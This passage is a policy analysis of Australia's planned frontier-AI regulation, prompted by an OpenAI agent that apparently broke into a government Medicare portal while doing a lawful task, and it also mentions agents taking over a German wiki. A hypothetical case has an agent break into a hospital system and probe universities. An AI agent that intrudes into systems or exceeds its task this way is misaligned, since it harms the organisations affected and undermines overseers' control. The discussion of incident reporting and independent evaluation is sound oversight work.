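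If an OpenAI employee had typed the same commands, prosecution would have been fairly simple. Here, staff gave the model a lawful question, the model chose the portal and found the way in, and OpenAI did not record what had happened for almost eight weeks. A court cannot convict a model, but a prosecutor might argue that the company was reckless to run one with reduced safeguards where it could reach live websites. That argument is harder to make about events in June than it would be about similar events now, because the attack on Hugging Face had not yet made the danger widely known.

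Nobody tested these arguments in court. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had begun no investigation or prosecution because they had received no formal report of a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That reason is procedural and does not establish that OpenAI's conduct was legal. The affected agency was part of the government, which had promised urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the police, so the lack of a report looks more like a decision not to pursue the company than an oversight.

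HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, acknowledged the problem of people claiming ignorance, saying it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

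To address this problem, a review that the government commissioned after the breach proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, so it would matter much less that no employee had intended it. The offence would probably not apply to what happened in June, since criminal laws rarely apply retroactively.

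### How much one case can show

The Medicare breach is good evidence about how OpenAI handles notification, but much weaker evidence about its other safety practices. It can't show, for example, whether the company's tests for biological risk are sound. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within a day or so of apologising to Australia, so a company that is slow to tell a victim about a breach can evidently still be cautious about releasing a model.

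OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach before any journalist or official had found it. But when a group of its agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The two cases suggest inconsistent disclosure more than a policy of secrecy.

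Government weaknesses also contributed to the breach. The portal was an old system, and Kwon described the intrusion as "not super-sophisticated". A criminal might have got in the same way without reporting it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The government asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform, and the Department of Home Affairs ordered a check of systems across government by March 2027, according to iTnews. OpenAI's email, though late, helped prompt these repairs.

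OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The dates when it discovered each incident and told the victim would be far better evidence than one Australian case, because they would show whether 29 days was unusual. But they would still leave out any incident that a developer missed or chose not to mention, so the cases that outsiders can study probably make voluntary disclosure look better than it is.

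The Medicare case is harder to interpret because the harm was minor. OpenAI may have seen little reason to hurry, and it might move faster if lives were at risk. But it also had relatively little to lose by being candid. A company whose agent had taken patients' records would face lawsuits and a much angrier public, so it would have a stronger motive to delay disclosure while it kept checking the facts.

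### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI has tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring and added controls to block live internet access. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

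Immediate notification addresses the 29-day delay, and the review may reveal further breaches that nobody has noticed, but both depend on OpenAI. If the company went back to waiting until it had all the facts, an Australian agency would have no obvious way to find out.

OpenAI promised technical support to the affected Australian agencies, and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders fund to help Australian government and industry strengthen their cyber defences. It also promised a taskforce of independent Australian experts. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*, the taskforce is to develop practical policy recommendations for managing the risks of increasingly capable agents, with a focus on better notification and coordination with government.

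The taskforce is due to make its proposals before the end of 2026 and appears not to have reported by early December. On 10 November, without waiting for the taskforce, the government accepted its own review's recommendation that AI companies be required to report such incidents, but it does not plan to introduce the necessary bill until 2027. Until parliament passes that bill, an Australian agency will still hear about a breach like this one only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

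## Australia's move from voluntary guidance to a planned regulator

Australia has no law written for frontier AI, but its government plans to introduce one in 2027. On 10 November 2026 it announced six duties for frontier developers and a new regulator to enforce them. The government had proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI in 2024, dropped them in December 2025 in favour of existing law and voluntary guidance, and begun to return to binding rules in July 2026.

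### Ten guardrails, then none

In September 2024 the industry department published a proposals paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Its ten guardrails would have required organisations, among other things, to manage risks, test their models, keep records, let people intervene in an AI system's decisions and give those affected a way to challenge them. Whether a system was high-risk depended mostly on its use, but the paper also proposed covering general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The government could have written the guardrails into existing laws, passed a framework law to guide changes to those laws, or passed a single AI law for the whole economy.

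Two months later, a Senate committee recommended the single law. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) proposed defining high-risk uses by principle, with a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models. McGrath and Reynolds, two senators from the conservative Coalition, disagreed. Their *Dissenting report* called for a policy that protected national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

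The government was still divided in August 2025, when Greg Sadler and colleagues asked 64 experts how well existing law dealt with five threats from AI. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) announced the results. The vast majority found the law inadequate for all five. Their top priority was models that give people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They rated the likely consequences as severe, meaning 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic harm, and 42% expected worse.

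Nobody can test such numbers in advance, so the exercise is better evidence of a gap in responsibility than of how many people AI would kill. Sadler's argument about that gap doesn't depend on the numbers. Australia has regulators for medical devices and aviation that can deal with AI in their own fields, but none was responsible for the underlying general-purpose models. He compared making Australian businesses responsible for a model's hidden flaws to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

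The government decided against new legislation. Under its National AI Plan of December 2025, it would rely on existing privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws, which apply whatever technology a company uses. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the plan also created an AI Safety Institute, with A$30 million to monitor harms and advise on regulation but no statutory powers. For major AI incidents, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* points to the government's existing crisis management framework.

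Economic growth was one reason the government held back from regulating AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, estimated that AI would likely raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, though with considerable uncertainty. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it warned that poorly designed regulation could stifle AI and recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Another reason was that AI has so many uses. As late as May 2026, the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said the government had not created a single AI regulator because AI would be in "every single part of our economy" (MLex, *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says*, 2026). The government's reply to the Senate committee, tabled in April 2026, about sixteen months after the committee's final report, similarly compared AI to electricity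 (Australian Government, 2026).

Scholars disagreed about the plan. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the decision to look for gaps in existing law before writing new law. The AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson thought it was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules", because AI agents carry out tasks as well as generating text. The Medicare breach later gave her argument some support, because cybercrime law normally applies only when a person intended to break in.

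### The July 2026 announcement

Albanese announced the return to binding rules at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, in a speech titled *AI in Australia's interests*. He promised mandatory Australian AI Standards and a new Office of AI in his department. The Medicare breach can't have prompted the announcement, because even OpenAI had no record of it until August. The speech also came a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

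The prime minister's main argument was that governments had regulated social media too late. GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* quotes him asking his audience to "imagine if the world had acted a decade ago". He rejected a pause, which he thought would cut Australia off from AI's benefits while leaving it exposed to risks created elsewhere. He also wanted AI companies to invest, and the text published by the Prime Minister of Australia calls the government "serious about attracting frontier AI investment". When an ABC interviewer asked whether voters' anxiety about jobs and safety had prompted the switch to more central control, he answered that the country could either let the change take its course or shape it.

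The policy did not yet focus on severe risk from frontier models. According to the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), the Standards would speed up approvals and make it easier to verify compliance with requirements on energy, water, safety and other matters. This description fits rules for data centres at least as well as rules for models. The party also promised that no company would train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

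Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency* complained of "feelgood sentiments in place of credible policy" and argued that the speech had failed to address the urgent problem of AI's effect on cybersecurity. The consumer safety priorities that followed on 20 July included shops that use surveillance to set individual prices, agents that buy things for people, and automated decisions by federal agencies, but they did not address cybersecurity either. However, the Attorney-General's Department noted that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems.

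Albanese already wanted binding standards before the breach, so the breach seems to have changed the content of the policy more than its direction. By November, the duties of frontier developers had become a central part of those standards.

### The regulator and its six duties

The November plan would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the six duties in the left-hand column below.

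| Proposed duty | What it could change | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Covers training and internal tests as well as finished products | Which controls, and how officials would check them abroad |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Makes risk assessment a legal duty | What counts as serious, and whether a company must ever withhold a model |
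| Allow independent evaluation | Companies could no longer refuse outside testing | How much access evaluators get, and when |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Companies could no longer choose whether to disclose | What counts as an incident, and how fast is "rapidly" |
| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | Turns one of the Seoul promises into law | What a framework must contain |
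| Respond to updated standards and rules | Lets the duties change with the technology | Who writes the updates, and how much notice companies get |

The first duty is unusually broad. China's chatbot filing rules apply once a company offers a service to the public, and Japan's draft also concentrates on services. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was for internal use, so neither approach would have required OpenAI to secure that training run. Australia's duty would cover such a run, provided the regulator could enforce it against work done in California.

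The fifth duty could prove weak unless parliament or the regulator specifies some of what a framework must contain, such as the risks a developer must test for and the results that would stop a release.

iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the regulator would be able to impose what ministers call "significant penalties", and that the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Officials told Information Age that the institute would carry out the independent assessments. Separating testing from enforcement might help the institute stay on good terms with developers while the regulator is stricter with them. But the institute is part of the industry department, whose National AI Plan seeks investment in data centres, so the institute's testers could face pressure similar to that on South Korea's science ministry.

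The institute also needs qualified testers. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where they were in the government's plan and how anyone would know they were capable. A$30 million would not go far if the institute had to examine every major model from several companies, which may each release several a year.

The plan can be reconciled with Charlton's objection to a single regulator, because the new body would supervise a handful of developers while existing regulators would still supervise the hospitals, banks and employers that use those developers' models. This division is also close to the one Sadler wanted, in which whoever can best manage each risk is responsible for it.

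Ministers gave several reasons for acting. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Albanese said the industry needed a "social licence", meaning public acceptance, and called Australia "a first mover in this space". The second claim is overstated, since South Korea's binding duties were already in force. The defence minister, Richard Marles, argued that AI companies must accept independent assessment of their models, and the home affairs minister, Burke, said the technology should not be "a free-for-all".

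### What the rapid review recommended

The government published the rapid review's 18 recommendations on the same day. The prime minister's department had led the review, which several agencies carried out after the Medicare breach. These are the recommendations that matter most for frontier developers:

- consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents involving agents
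- explore ways to protect companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities
- consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation
- consider a separate offence of failing to prevent harm by a model

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but accepting a recommendation to "consider" something doesn't commit it to acting. Incident reporting is the firmest of the four because it is also one of the six duties. The new offence is less certain. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that the Attorney-General's Department, the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs will study the criminal law changes.

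To convict a company of failing to prevent harm, a court would have to judge which precautions were reasonable, and the six duties could help it decide. If a company's AI agent hacked a bank, prosecutors could ask whether the company had met the security standard in force at the time. A company that had met it would have a strong defence, which would give developers another reason to comply.

The government has not released the full review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, and a detailed account of weaknesses in government systems could help an attacker. But without the full review, outsiders can't check Marles's claim that it "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place". A portal with good protections would probably have detected the intrusion, or at least recorded it in a way that someone noticed before September.

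### What the parliamentary committee added

Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before the government knew about the breach. The committee sent the prime minister early advice in a letter dated 12 October, and each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in that letter. In late November it published its final report, "Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way", with 46 non-binding recommendations.

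The committee specified some details that ministers had left vague. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents, active monitoring of risks, outside audits and more money for the AI Safety Institute. It also wants a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, which could question both the regulator and the companies.

The committee envisages embedded independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. Amodei had proposed the same kind of access in September, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised it voluntarily. A legal duty would stop a company from withdrawing access when an evaluator became inconvenient, and could also bind companies that never promised it.

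Few frontier models are likely to be trained in Australia soon, so the committee suggested that developers training elsewhere could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. For instance, a British evaluator working inside a developer's offices could pass findings to Australia. Companies would not have to host a separate team for every country, and the arrangement would suit Australia because its own institute is small.

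But Australia would then depend on foreign officials whose first duty is to their own governments. The American institute might learn of a dangerous cyber capability and be unable to tell Australia because Washington had classified the information. The committee recorded evidence that foreign export controls, even those of close allies, can affect Australia's access to advanced models. Foreign governments could cut off information in the same way. An agreement that specified what the institutes must share, and how quickly, would reduce this risk.

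The committee also recommended that Australian agencies get early access to models when developers train them in Australia. This gives the government a safety reason to attract data centres. But the frontier companies told the committee that copyright arrangements were a barrier to training there, and the government has promised artists strong protection. The government may have to choose between loosening copyright rules and accepting less direct oversight of training.

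The committee broadened its position on limited-use protection between October and November. Its letter covered information that companies voluntarily disclose about unauthorised activity. The final report extends the protection to information that companies are legally required to provide. Regulators could not use that information to impose a penalty, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence.

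### Following one incident report

To see how these parts could fit together, suppose a Californian developer with Australian customers is training an agent, and on 1 March the agent breaks into a Brisbane hospital's staff rostering system and copies some passwords. Suppose also that parliament has adopted the committee's proposals and set a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, the period New York plans to use.

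The developer's monitoring flags the intrusion on 2 March, so the first report is due by 5 March. The company sends it on 4 March. The company names the hospital, warns that the agent may have taken passwords, and says staff are still checking whether the agent reached patients' records. The regulator calls the hospital, which replaces the passwords that afternoon.

The AI Safety Institute then tries to find out why it happened. An evaluator embedded at the company's offices reads the training run's logs and searches other runs for similar behaviour. She finds that the agent also probed two universities. The regulator warns both and asks the company to pause that kind of task until it has fixed the network controls.

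Next, the regulator has to decide whether the company broke its duty to maintain security controls. It can't use the report of 4 March to impose a penalty, but it can ask the hospital for its server records and use them to work out how the agent got in. If those records and other independent evidence show that the company ran an agent with unrestricted internet access, the regulator could fine the company. Finally, officials might update the standards so that other developers have to close the same gap.

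The legislation would have to define "independent evidence". The regulator asked for the hospital's records only because the report named the hospital. If the protection covers everything officials find by following up a report, a company could gain near-immunity by reporting first. If it covers only the words of the report, the company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. The same question applies to the embedded evaluator's findings, because she works with information the law requires the company to provide.

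Suppose instead that the company waits until 20 March, 15 days after the deadline. Limited-use protection shouldn't stop the regulator from punishing the delay, since otherwise the deadline would mean little. But the regulator would have to prove that the company knew on 2 March, and the proof would be in the company's own records, which is another reason to have an evaluator on site.

The process also depends on the incident being reportable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. An Australian law limited to deaths, injuries or major losses would also exclude the hospital case. The rapid review's broader categories of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents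 involving agents would cover it.

### What the government has not decided

The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". A company can't tell from this definition whether the law would apply to it. Piper Alderman mentions compute, capability and revenue as possible tests. A compute threshold as high as South Korea's might cover very few models, and a revenue test could leave out a developer that gives a powerful model away. A capability test would track the danger most closely, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether its developer had any duties.

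Open-weight models would be especially hard to cover because the duties would fall on companies that "wish to operate in Australia". A Chinese developer with no Australian office, customers or servers may not be operating there in any legal sense, even if thousands of Australians download its model.

The size of the penalties is also undecided, as is whether directors and senior officers would be personally liable. For the largest companies, personal liability could matter more than a fine, since an executive can't pass a criminal conviction on to shareholders. It might also make staff reluctant to record problems in writing, which would make incidents harder to investigate.

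The government has not announced a start date, and reports differ on the timetable. According to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, the bill should reach parliament in early 2027. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reported that the government planned to issue national AI standards by the end of 2026. Both could be right if the government issues the standards before it legislates, but the standards alone would not create the new penalties. On 2 December, Piper Alderman still described the reforms as subject to further legislative and regulatory processes.

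### Cost and investment

The Productivity Commission's warning about poorly designed rules applies to the November plan. Having to host Australian evaluators, meet a separate security standard and report on Australian forms could deter some developers. Australian businesses would then lose some of the productivity gains the government hopes for from AI.

These costs depend heavily on the details. A short notice after a break-in costs a developer very little, and OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. Embedded evaluators cost more, but Australia could avoid much of the duplication by recognising the work of foreign institutes. Most Australian companies would have no new duties because they don't develop frontier models.

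Businesses that commented publicly have mostly asked for practical rules rather than none. After the July speech, Nicole Quinn of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that guardrails were vital but policy had to remain pragmatic, according to CFOtech Australia. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives called the committee's recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them. But their companies supply software and security services, and would probably have few duties under the rules.

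The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators to pay for public computing. The levy would cost a profitable developer far more than filing incident reports. The academy also criticised the committee for not recommending any concrete way to share the gains from AI.

### Everyday harms

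The abandoned guardrails would have covered a bank that used AI to refuse loans or an employer that used it to reject applicants. The November duties cover neither, unless the company also develops a frontier model. When the government dropped the guardrails, Sophia Duan of La Trobe University objected that Australia still needed clearer rules for high-risk AI and that trustworthy AI "requires more than voluntary guidance". A frontier regulator does not meet that objection, and far more Australians will deal with an automated decision about a job, a loan or a benefit this year than will encounter a rogue agent.

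The government can answer that it is handling these harms separately. From 10 December 2026, organisations that use automated decision-making will have new transparency duties, and the consumer safety priorities cover some other common uses. The committee also asked the government to look at chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice, and at AI that monitors workers. Existing regulators know more about lending or employment than a small team of frontier specialists would.

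But although the transparency duties will be law, much of the other separate work consists of options and recommendations. There is a reasonable case for dealing first with severe risks, which had no regulator, as long as the government doesn't treat the frontier law as a replacement for the guardrails it dropped.

### The inquiry's independence

Civil society groups doubted that the joint committee would challenge the industry. The campaign group GetUp called the inquiry a "stitch up" and petitioned the independent MP Kate Chaney for a genuine one. After the October hearing, *AI Select Committee*, an opinion piece on the Australia Institute's site The Point, asked whether the process was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch".

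Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, was disappointed that the committee hadn't asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't supplied those questions himself (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Expert advice might well have helped, but the committee was responsible for preparing for its own witness.

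A more serious complaint was that the government had vetted the letter of 12 October. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported this accusation and one senator's concern about interference. If ministers influenced the letter, its close match with the six duties is weak evidence that parliament had reached the same view independently.

The opposition, not the government, proposed the committee, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026). Duniam is a member of the opposition. The final report goes further than the government's announcement on embedded evaluators and data centre licences. It also contains a dissent from Senator Pocock, who wanted AI companies to seek permission before training on copyrighted work and opposed any change to copyright law for three years.

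The recommendation on limited-use protection fits either reading. Safety researchers want the protection because it encourages companies to report early, and companies want it because it reduces their legal risk. The government has agreed to explore the idea but hasn't said how much protection it would give, so the draft bill will be better evidence of who influenced the policy than the committee's hearings were.
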